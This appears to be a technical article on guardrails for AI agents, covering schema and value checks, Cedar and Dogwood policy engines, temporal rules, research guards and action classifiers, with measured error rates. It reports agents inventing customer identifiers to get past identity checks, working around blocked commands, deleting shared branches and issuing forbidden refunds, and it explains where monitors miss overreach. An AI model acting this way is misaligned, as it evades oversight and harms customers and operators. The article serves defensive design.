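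In OpenAI's 2024 tests, training alone brought a model to 93% on a benchmark of complicated schemas, and adding constrained decoding brought it to 100%. Even with constrained decoding, the model may refuse the request or reach its length limit before the answer is complete. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, described a rarer failure in which the model keeps writing technically valid output without ever finishing. The harness should therefore confirm that an answer is complete before acting on it.

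### Checking the values

Suppose a customer's order number is 48231, but the model swaps two digits:

`{"order": "48213", "item": "lamp", "amount": 60.00}`

Every field is present and has the right type. Order 48213 exists and also contains a $60 lamp, but it belongs to someone else. If the payment software refunds the card on the order, a stranger receives the money.

To catch this, code has to compare the values with the retailer's own records. Besides the order's age and any earlier refund, it can check whether the order belongs to the logged-in customer and contains the item at that price.

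The customer's identity must come from the login, not from the message or the model. Otherwise, both the order number and the name the code checks it against could come from a fraudster or a model error. The last check should also run at the moment of payment, in case a staff member has refunded the lamp in the meantime.

Developers need to plan what happens when a check fails. For example, if the code only reports that an order number is wrong, the model may guess another one. It is safer to show the model a list of the customer's own orders, and to send the case to a person after two failures.

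These checks work only for facts the retailer has on record, which don't include whether the lamp arrived broken. Rules that depend on what the agent did earlier, such as a limit on refunds per customer, also need a log of its actions.

### Whether strict formats make answers worse

Developers have long suspected that a model reasons worse when its output must follow a strict format. Three studies from 2026 tested this and differ on how much harm the constraint itself does.

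Constrained decoding can make a very small model much less accurate. In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether the prompt merely asked for the format or constrained decoding enforced it, but enforcing it reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as a 180-minute meeting instead of a 30-minute one. A calendar would accept that entry, just as the payment system accepts the refund to the stranger.

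In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models on problems in mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while enforcing it accounted for only 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then convert the answer in a second call recovered most of the loss. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2, but the models generated roughly twice as much text.

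Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked to use a specific format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points of accuracy in mathematics when OpenAI's service enforced XML, a less common format, because the model wrote placeholders instead of answers. It did not have this problem with JSON, the usual format for tool calls.

The latest of the three, *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), is the most favourable. It tested open models and found that enforcement matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. It also offers a proof that enforcement cannot make the correct answer less likely, provided the constraint allows that answer, because enforcement divides the answer's probability by Z, which is never more than 1. In the table above, this division produces the rise from 72% to 96%.

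The proof assumes only one correct way to write the answer, but the same JSON object can list its fields in several orders. If the schema forbids the order the model would naturally use, accuracy can still fall, which is one possible explanation for Ray's result.

Nguyen and colleagues also distinguished limits on format from limits on values. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the value limit allowed only four-letter answers. Value limits produced gains of up to 17.4%, and these gains were more consistent than those from format limits. This result favours giving the refund agent a schema that accepts only the prices in the order, rather than any number.

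The evidence supports letting the model reason in ordinary text first and enforcing the format only on the final tool call. Enforcing a format probably reduces accuracy only slightly in large commercial models, but none of the three studies tested the largest ones. Lee and colleagues caution against applying their results to tool calls, where the required format may be part of what makes an answer correct. A company that runs a small model on its own hardware should measure how often the model's actions are correct, as well as how often they are valid.

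Unnecessary formatting costs money even when the answers are good. LangChain's *Customer Experience (CX) Agents in Production* (2026) reports that LATAM Airlines found the specialist agents behind its travel assistant were structuring their output when no other software needed it. The extra structuring added about 15% to response time and token use. LATAM now structures the output once, at the end.

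### When scripts meet unforeseen cases

Nick Ung of the ride-hailing company Lyft argued that overly scripted workflows stop agents from handling anything their developers did not anticipate, as reported in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026). At the refund desk, someone who received the lamp as a gift has no order under their own name, so the fixed workflow would reject them at the ownership check even though their claim may be valid.

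Such cases can be common. LATAM's assistant at first classified 13% of messages as out of scope, and the team assumed that people were testing it or asking about unrelated things. When the team read the conversations, they found that 95% of those messages were legitimate requests that the assistant had no way to handle, for example about baggage or check-in. Adding a customer-care agent reduced the out-of-scope share to 1%.

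Salesforce's customer-service agent began recommending competitors' software, so the company told it never to mention another company's product. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* recounts that the agent then could not help customers connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. The company replaced the ban with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. The new instruction works better in conversation, but it is too vague to control a payment.

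Lorica answers the objection by proposing limits on what an agent may do without prescribing how it reasons. Lyft sends sensitive cases involving fraud or safety to people, but does not dictate every step in other cases. The refund agent could likewise ask questions and look up records in any order, while code blocked the refund tool until the checks had passed. It could then learn that the lamp was a gift and pass the case to a person with the details. In a loose parallel, Nguyen and colleagues found that limits on the final answer helped consistently, whereas forcing a model to begin its reasoning with a set phrase had mixed results and lowered one model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

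Lyft's own practice is more scripted than the objection suggests. LangChain's *How Lyft Built a Self-Serve AI Agent Platform with LangGraph and LangSmith*, written by a Lyft engineer, explains that engineers hand-build the agents for complex, high-stakes work such as damage claims, while support specialists write prompts for simpler agents. Many early prompts handled the usual case well but failed when, for instance, a driver changed the subject halfway through. Lyft responded with a template that requires numbered phases and a way to exit each one. The model can still depart from these phases, so they suit conversations better than payments.

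A company can also choose between a script and free reasoning for each request. The Italian telecoms company Fastweb + Vodafone does this in an assistant for its call-centre staff, according to LangChain. If a question matches a documented troubleshooting procedure, code follows the procedure step by step, checking each condition against live data. Open-ended questions go to a separate search system.

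### Maturity

Commercial products offer constrained decoding as an option. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists it as generally available for the company's current models, but developers have to switch it on for each tool. OpenAI offers a similar setting. Sanders explained that it was off by default in 2024 because the first request with a new schema is slow and the service does not support every schema. Some platforms still have this delay. AWS warns that its Bedrock service may need a few minutes to prepare a new grammar, which it then stores for 24 hours. A new schema for every order would therefore be impractical on Bedrock, and a retailer using it would have to check the price in its own code.

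Fixed workflows are also available commercially. Salesforce recommends its new builder for all new agents, but the developer still decides which steps to script. Value checks are ordinary software, but each company has to write its own because they depend on its records and refund policy.

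## Checking each action against written rules

The checks in a fixed workflow are part of its code, so a retailer with separate agents for refunds, exchanges and phone calls would have to write the same refund limit three times and keep the copies consistent. A *policy engine* keeps such limits in one place. It is ordinary software that allows or denies each tool call according to written rules, and it always gives the same answer for the same facts. The agent can plan its own steps because the engine checks each call before the call takes effect.

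### One refund through a policy engine

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells an engine called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. It has been on general sale since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Suppose the refund agent asks to pay back $60 for the broken lamp:

1. The request goes to a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. The gateway holds the request while the engine decides.
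2. The engine reads the caller's identity from a signed login token. The model does not write this token, so it cannot give itself a more powerful role.
3. The engine reads the tool's name and the arguments, here the order number and $60. The model wrote these, so they may be wrong.
4. The engine compares the request with every rule that applies to it.
5. If any *forbid* rule matches, the engine denies the call. If no forbid rule matches and at least one *permit* rule does, it allows the call. If no rule matches, it denies the call.
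6. The gateway passes an allowed call on to the refund tool. The engine logs its decision either way, so that staff can check it later.

The order of evaluation in step 5 comes from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. Cedar is the open-source language in which companies write these rules. The following rule permits refunds under $200 and adapts an example from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*:

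```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<refund desk gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 200
};
```

The first part allows a logged-in user to call the refund tool through the retailer's gateway. The `when` part requires the login to carry the role "refund-agent" and the amount to be below 200. The engine allows the $60 refund but denies the $6,000 refund with the misplaced decimal point and the $360 refund for all six lamps. It also denies a refund of exactly $200, which the retailer may not have intended.

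The limit also has to be in the same unit the refund tool uses. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, Cedar treats whole numbers and decimals as different types, and this comparison is for whole numbers. If the tool counts in cents, a $200 limit has to be written as 20000, because a limit of 200 would block every refund of $2 or more.

Under *denial by default*, the agent can do only what some rule permits. It cannot issue the unauthorised $20 voucher, because no rule permits vouchers. If the retailer forgets a rule, legitimate work stops and someone complains. In a system that allowed everything except listed actions, a forgotten rule would let a harmful action through, perhaps without anyone noticing. The gateway also hides tools that the rules would always deny, so the model does not waste steps on them.

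AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why the check sits outside the model. Companies should treat the model as untrusted, since an error or a planted instruction can override anything in its prompt. Replit's code freeze failed this way. Checks inside each tool's code are more robust, but if a company has many tools, its rules end up scattered across them and are hard to audit.

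The policy engine checks only the calls that go through the gateway. A gateway in front of the PocketOS agent's usual tools would not have stopped the deletion, because the request went straight to Railway. A policy engine therefore depends on the network and credential limits described earlier. AWS lets customers close one route around the gateway for agents that it hosts. Since June 2026, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, customers can make a hosted agent refuse any request that did not come through the gateway.

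Speed is rarely an obstacle. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* says developers report typical decision times under a millisecond, whereas a call to a language model usually takes seconds. However, a Cedar rule can use the caller's login details and the arguments of the current call, but it cannot look up an order. If the model swaps two digits in the order number and requests a $60 refund on a stranger's order, the rule above allows it.

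### Rules about earlier actions

An agent can also break a policy through a series of calls that are each acceptable on their own. Three $190 refunds to the same customer are each under the $200 limit but total $570. A refund to the right person for the right amount may still be wrong if nobody verified the customer's identity first.

Logicians write such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. "Verify identity before refunding" becomes:

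always ( refund(c) → once verified(c) )

Here c stands for any customer, the arrow means "if, then", and "once" means "at some earlier point". At every step, if the agent refunds customer c, someone must already have verified c. The engine keeps a record of earlier calls and tests the formula against it each time:

| Calls so far | Next call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Anna's order | Refund Anna | Deny |
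| Verify Anna, look up Anna's order | Refund Anna | Allow |
| Verify Ben, look up Anna's order | Refund Anna | Deny |

"Once" never expires, so one verification in the morning would still permit refunds that night. It also permits any number of refunds. The operator "since" solves the second problem:

always ( refund(c) → ( no completed refund to c ) since approved(c) )

This formula holds only if someone approved a refund to c and no refund to c has gone through since then, so each approval covers one refund.

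AWS added history rules to its engine in August 2026, using a new language called Dogwood that extends Cedar. If the retailer has a tool that verifies customers and returns their customer number, it can add this clause to the refund rule:

```
when temporal {
  formerly within 10m
    AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___verify_customer"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      output.customerId: context.input.customerId
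    }
}
```

The clause requires a successful verification in the last ten minutes. It also requires the customer number in the refund request to match the one the verification returned, so the model cannot make one up. A similar clause could require that the agent has looked up the order it is refunding. This would catch the error if the model swapped digits in the order number between the lookup and the refund, but not if it swapped them before the lookup.

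The retailer has to put this clause in the same rule as the $200 limit. If it wrote two separate permit rules, a request would need to satisfy only one of them, so the agent could refund $5,000 to a verified customer or $190 to an unverified one.

A rule that limits a running total can fail in a subtler way when an agent makes several requests at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) takes an example from AWS's own announcement, in which a rule caps total transfers at $5,000 and an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, it finds a total of zero each time and allows all three. Changing one word in the rule, so that it adds up requested transfers instead, makes it deny the third.

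History rules in AgentCore also apply only within a *session*, a group of calls that share an identifier. The caller supplies the identifier, and each new session starts with an empty history, so AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a limit on the number of calls won't stop a determined caller. The history goes back at most 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, so no rule can check whether the retailer refunded the same lamp last week. The retailer needs its own records for that, and the payment service should still enforce any daily spending cap.

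### AgentSpec, Agent-C and LEANGUARD

Researchers have built several systems that enforce rules over an agent's history. They differ mainly in which facts a rule can use and what happens after a violation.

AgentSpec is a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. At the refund desk, a refund request could trigger a rule that stops the tool call if nobody has verified the customer. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises AgentSpec because its rules cannot refer to the data behind the tools, such as who owns an order.

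Their own system, Agent-C, can use that data. Under one of its rules, an agent can read a customer's order only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the customer it returned owns the order. Agent-C translates the rule into logical formulas and gives them to a *solver*, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together.

Agent-C applies the rule while the model is writing the call, much as constrained decoding enforces an output format. If the call would break the rule, Agent-C goes back and makes the model write something else, penalizing repeats of the same mistake. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers do not fully reveal. For their models, Agent-C instead rejects the whole call if it breaks the rule and requests another.

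Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. With open-weight models, agents followed the rules 37.79% of the time without a guard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Two commercial models from 2025 also completed more tasks without breaking a rule:

| Model | Rules followed: no guard | Rules followed: Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules: no guard | Tasks completed within the rules: Agent-C |
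|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

In one task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The shop's policy, which was in the prompt, forbade this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

LEANGUARD adds mathematical proof. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write their rules in Lean, a programming language whose software can check proofs. LEANGUARD has permit and forbid rules, as Cedar does, and also *requirements*, which must hold in addition to any permit. It decides as follows:

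allow = (at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no forbid holds) and (no error occurred)

The retailer could write "verify identity first" once, as a requirement that applies to every refund rule, which would avoid the mistake with the two separate permits.

The last condition makes LEANGUARD *fail closed*, so it denies a call when it cannot evaluate a rule. Suppose a rule allows a refund if the order is not cancelled, and the order's status is missing. LEANGUARD denies the call, whereas a careless program might treat "missing" as "not cancelled" and pay. Commercial products do not always fail closed. AWS's gateway has a separate feature that limits how often callers can use a tool, and this feature lets a request through when the check has a temporary fault.

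LEANGUARD also records an allowed call before the tool runs. This prevents the problem with simultaneous transfers for calls that the rules allow only once. For example, the agent cannot send the same refund again while it waits for the payment system to respond.

Sankar and colleagues proved that LEANGUARD's decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules. The proof does not cover whether the rules express what the company wanted, whether the order database is correct, or whether some calls bypass the check. It also does not cover what the agent writes to customers, including promises like the one Air Canada had to honour.

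### What a runtime check can guarantee

Some policies cannot be perfectly enforced by any check of this kind, however well written. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Shawn Ray (2026) considers a check that acts just before each action and cannot undo it afterwards. Ray proves that two conditions must hold for such a check to stop every violation and never interfere with an agent that follows the policy. The policy must be a *safety policy*, meaning that every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can repair it. The check must also have enough memory to recognise that moment.

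"Never refund one customer more than $500 a day" is a safety policy because the check can stop the refund that would take the total past $500. "Send nothing after the user withdraws access" is another. Ray's counterexample is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the agent asks to pay, blocking the payment may stop an agent that was about to confirm, but if the check allows it, the confirmation may never arrive.

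A system that can hold payments back does not have this problem, because it can release each payment when the confirmation arrives. For example, a retailer could keep refunds pending until midnight. The retailer could also change the policy to require confirmation before payment, which a simple check can enforce.

Ray's proof assumes that the check receives a true answer to every question in the rules. That is reasonable for "is the amount below $200?" but not for "does this message contain personal data?", which needs judgment. For such questions, Ray shows that there is a best possible trade-off between the false-negative rate (the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless actions that it blocks). Adding software around the judge cannot improve this trade-off unless the software brings in new information.

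AWS lets companies run a new rule in a log-only mode, which records what the rule would have decided without blocking anything. This is a good way to find rules that would block ordinary refunds. But once a rule starts blocking calls, the agent tries again, takes another route or gives up. Ray shows that records from an agent that was never blocked may not be enough to predict this behaviour. To see how the agent reacts, a company has to run it with the rule switched on, preferably in a test environment.

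### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the most pessimistic experiment on blocking, studied these reactions in 2,970 simulated conversations on τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. It compared an agent working alone with two versions in which a verifier reviewed each action before it took effect. In one of these versions, the verifier's prompt also contained the company's rules.

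The researchers counted a task as a full success only if the agent followed the rules throughout. For n tasks, the *safe success rate* is:

SSR = (1/n) × Σ successᵢ × (1 − violationᵢ)

For task i, successᵢ is 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise, and violationᵢ is 1 if the agent broke any rule along the way and 0 otherwise. Suppose the refund agent reaches the right result in 80 of 100 cases but skips the identity check in 30 of those 80. Its ordinary success rate is 80%, but its safe success rate is only 50%. The 30 cases with a skipped check are unsafe successes, which a company would miss if it looked only at final results.

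Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of violations, yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. The agents rarely recovered from a blocked action. After at least one block, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21% of tasks in the easier setting and almost none of the complex shop tasks. The reviewing also increased the text the models processed by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

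The paper defines the 94% figure in two ways. In the abstract, it is the share of rule-breaking actions that the verifier intercepted. In the introduction, it is the share of conversations in which the verifier intercepted such an action. A conversation can contain many actions, so the second figure could be 94% even if the verifier missed most violations.

The verifier also did not always prevent the violations it caught. The agent had three attempts at each turn, and if the verifier rejected all of them, the system accepted the last one by default so that the conversation could continue. The researchers counted any resulting violation against the agent, so the safe success rate reflects these cases. A production engine would instead keep refusing, and the task would then fail safely or go to a person.

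The verifier was the same small language model as the agent, not a policy engine. Most unsafe successes came from agents that made up a customer's identifier to get past the identity check. A model that reads the conversation may accept an invented identifier because it looks plausible, but a rule that compares it with the login or an earlier lookup would reject it. Sah and colleagues propose stricter checks of this kind.

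LEANGUARD's results are much better. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data when they had no guard, and none with LEANGUARD. Task success was 72.7% without a guard and 70.9% with it, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.21).

That result depends on telling the agent why the system refused its call. When LEANGUARD reported only that the call had failed, the success rate fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.007). The smallest models often sent the same call again. Agents repeated calls less often when they were given the reason and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". But they still met the missing requirement and completed the action in only 9.1% of cases, up from 5.5%.

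Individual models also differed from the average. With explanations, one of the small models gained 4.4 percentage points, while the largest lost 6.5. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some of this variation is probably noise. The 33 forbidden calls came from 28 of roughly 1,390 unguarded conversations, so serious violations were rare and preventing them could change the success rate only slightly.

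Rules that permit too little reduce task success far more. In a separate test built around attacks, LEANGUARD let the agents read data but not change it. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5% because most of them required changing data. Success barely changed in telecoms, where few tasks required this.

The two papers' findings are compatible, since Sah and colleagues paired small agents with an equally small reviewer that let actions through after three attempts, while Sankar and colleagues used fixed rules with access to the shop's records. Agent-C's results also suggest that exact rules need not reduce how many tasks agents complete safely, since its table above counts only tasks completed within the rules. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks, models and measures differ, and none of the three papers tested the strongest models of late 2026.

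### Turning a policy into correct rules

A policy engine enforces rules as written, which may differ from what the company meant. Most company policies are written in ordinary language, and a person or a model has to translate them into rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, calls this translation the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations had the right meaning.

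That benchmark used the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which a programmer describes a starting situation, a goal and the effects of each possible action. Describing a whole planning problem is harder than writing a refund limit, so the figure probably understates how well current models write short Cedar rules. But the same kind of failure can occur in Cedar, where a translated rule can be technically valid and still differ in meaning from the original.

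Software can find some of these errors. Cedar has no loops and no memory, so a program can convert each rule into a mathematical formula and examine every possible request at once. AWS gives examples of what its analysis finds:

- A rule requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", so it can never permit anything. Its author meant "or".
- A rule permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order.
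- One rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for the same customers. The second rule makes the first useless.
- An editor adds a condition to an exception, expecting to make the rule stricter. The exception now applies less often, so the rule permits more than before.

This analysis cannot detect when a sensible rule differs from what the company intended. For example, *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a policy of allowing refunds up to and including $500, but the rule below it permits only refunds under $500. An automated check would not flag this rule because it is consistent and neither too broad nor impossible to satisfy.

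History rules are more vulnerable to mistakes because they are more complicated and AWS's analysis does not support them. InfoQ reports that AWS created Dogwood as a separate language so that ordinary Cedar rules would remain fully analysable. In AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a fictional bank wants to cap the trades in one session at $60,000, but the printed rule adds up amounts from requests for market prices instead of trades. The bank also wants prices no more than a minute old, but its rule requires prices from the last 30 seconds.

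The researchers' own rules have similar gaps. The shop in τ-bench allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. Agent-C's printed rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". On its own, that condition would also accept a stranger's gift card, which is the attack *LEANGUARD* uses as its opening example. A model drafted LEANGUARD's rules and people corrected them by hand, but two were still stricter than the shop's policy, and those two stopped 164 calls.

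AWS now offers a tool that converts whole policy documents into Dogwood rules, according to *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. This saves work, but someone who knows the policy still has to check the result. The simplest way is to test the rules on a list of example requests with known right answers, especially requests at the policy's limits. Testing refunds of $199, $200 and $201 would show whether the rule allows refunds under $200 or up to $200.

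There is little research behind these findings. A review by Dantas and colleagues graded the certainty of nine main claims in the field and gave seven the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings, and the verifier tax rests on one. The review also describes the 94% as a share of unsafe actions and omits the source paper's other definition. Its main search ended in May 2026, before LEANGUARD appeared, and only one reviewer did the original screening.

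### Maturity

Commercial products offer rules for single calls as an option. Once a company attaches a set of rules to an AgentCore gateway, the gateway denies every call by default, but the company has to write the rules and route its tools through the gateway. The method is older than AI agents, and the main risk is a badly written rule.

AgentCore, a commercial product, has also offered rules over histories as an option, but only since August 2026. It allows up to 25 of them per engine, and changing one ends every open session, so a customer in the middle of a refund might have to verify their identity again. The open-source version of Dogwood is for experiments, and AWS advises against using it in production. Agent-C and LEANGUARD, which offer stronger guarantees, are research prototypes.

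## Using a second model to approve or block actions

Companies increasingly use an *action classifier*, a model that reads a proposed action in context and decides whether to allow or block it, for questions a policy engine can't answer. A policy engine can confirm that a refund is under $200 and that the order belongs to the customer, but it can't judge from a photo whether the lamp is broken, or work out whether a developer who wanted a tidier repository also wanted the agent to delete the team's shared branches. The classifier is less dependable than a policy engine because it can get a clear case wrong and may answer the same question differently the next time.

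### When the answer depends on the request

A *force-push* replaces the shared copy of a code branch with the agent's version and can erase colleagues' work. Anthropic explains that under Claude Code's rules, a user who writes "clean up the repo" has not authorised a force-push, but a user who writes "force-push this branch" has. The agent's command may be identical in both cases, so a written rule would either block the force-push the second user requested or allow one the first user did not authorise.

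A reviewing model sometimes can't tell from the command alone whether to approve an action. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes the reviewing model in Cursor, the coding agent that PocketOS was using. Gomes and McPeak point out in it that `python script.py` runs whatever the file contains, so the reviewer may have to open the file. The refund desk has the same problem. A full refund without a return may be right for a shattered lamp and wrong for one with a scratched base, but the two tool calls look alike.

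The first widely used guard models judged text. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, labels a prompt or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe according to a list of categories such as violence and illegal weapons. That suits a chatbot, which only produces text, but an agent can also take harmful actions that contain no offensive words. Whether a force-push is harmful, for example, depends on what is in the repository and whether anyone asked for the change. In 2026, the makers of coding agents began releasing classifiers that judge actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced one as a research preview in March, and OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for its agent Codex.

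### How auto mode handles an action

Auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier's, but most actions never reach the classifier. As Anthropic described the design in March, it sorts them into three tiers:

1. **Safe tools and the user's own rules.** Reading and searching files go ahead at once, as do commands that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends very broad approvals, such as "any Python command", because they would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier.
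2. **File edits inside the project.** These also go ahead, because the user can review them later in version control.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new sub-agents and changes to files elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Allowed actions then run. If the model flags an action, it reads the same text again with a different final instruction, which tells it to reason carefully before deciding. The server can reuse most of the computation from the first reading, and only flagged actions take the extra time.

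For example, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete shared branches. It used a shell command, so the attempt would reach the third tier. The classifier should block it because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so a sentence like "the user implicitly approved this earlier" can't affect the classifier's decision. The harness also removes tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive. But without those results, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

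When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at catching overreach. It missed the fewest cases when shown only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions the user had plainly requested. Anthropic has since given it a few facts from the harness. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks for unsaved work and passes the result to the classifier.

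The rules are written in ordinary English and have an order of precedence. *Hard* rules, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders, hold even if the user asks for the action. *Soft* rules cover destructive actions like force-pushes, and either a listed exception or a specific request from the user can override them. A user can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", but Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that this limit can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation. A user who needs a firm guarantee can write a deny rule, which ordinary software enforces before the classifier runs.

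After a block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the decision. If the block was a mistake, the agent therefore usually has to make one more attempt, but the task doesn't end. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

Delegated tasks need separate checks because a sub-agent receives its instructions from the main agent, and a classifier monitoring only the sub-agent would mistake those instructions for a user's request. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the sub-agent starts and reviews its work when it finishes. If the final review finds a problem, auto mode adds a warning to the sub-agent's report but still delivers it to the main agent.

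### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The false-positive rate comes from the first set and the false-negative rates from the other two.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
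| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage, which uses reasoning, removes about 95% of the false alarms but also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had correctly flagged. Of every 100 overreaching actions, the first stage lets about 7 through and the second releases about 10 more.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but approved it on weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix that was worth the other errors it caused.

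The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. About 9 were missed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. That interval accounts for sampling error but not for how the cases were selected. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

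The effect of these rates depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose 10,000 actions reach the classifier and 10 of them are dangerous. If N is the number of actions and D the number of dangerous ones, then:

dangerous actions blocked = D × (1 − false-negative rate) = 10 × 0.83 = 8.3

harmless actions blocked = (N − D) × false-positive rate = 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

The classifier blocks about 48 actions, of which only one in six is dangerous, and lets 1.7 dangerous actions through. Given the interval above, it could let through anywhere from 0.9 to 3. The first stage alone would let through only 0.7, but it would also block 849 harmless actions, or about 91 for every dangerous one it blocked, so developers would probably switch it off.

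Mistakes are more common at the refund desk than in the coding example. If 100 of 10,000 refunds are wrong and a reviewer had the same error rates, it would stop 83 wrong refunds and about 40 correct ones. Two-thirds of its blocks would be justified, compared with a sixth for coding, even though the reviewer is no better. A company therefore can't judge a classifier by the share of its blocks that are correct unless it also knows how often the agent errs.

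### Two independent tests

Results were much worse on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the scope or risk of the work was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones. Part of the reason is that the classifier never reviews second-tier actions, file edits inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253. When the usual command for cleaning up old files was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing the underlying records directly.

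The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the workload was so different. Their results are a poor estimate of everyday performance, but they suggest that auto mode works best when users say exactly what they want. If a team writes vague instructions, more than 17% of overreach will probably get through.

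Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, tested how much unnecessary access a defence leaves open. They used 97 simulated banking, travel and office tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and update the rent payment. The researchers offered each defence the calls this task needs, along with others it doesn't need, such as redirecting a different payment to a stranger. They weighted each unnecessary call by its potential harm, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment, and calculated the share that the defence allowed:

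leakage = weight of unnecessary calls allowed ÷ weight of all unnecessary calls offered

Auto mode scored 0.30. Four research systems scored between 0.08 and 0.13 in their standard settings, and a simple list of permitted tools with no limits on their arguments scored 0.36. But auto mode reduced the share of tasks completed by only 3.4 percentage points, compared with 35.1 for one of the research systems using the same reviewing model.

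An agent can stay useful without a permissive classifier. Progent, a research system that writes a list of permitted calls for each task and updates it as results arrive, scored 0.10 with that model without reducing the number of tasks completed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to auto mode, because Anthropic designed it to stop destructive, irreversible or outward-facing actions in software work, not to enforce least privilege in a bank. Sharma and colleagues also gave auto mode each call without the earlier steps of the task.

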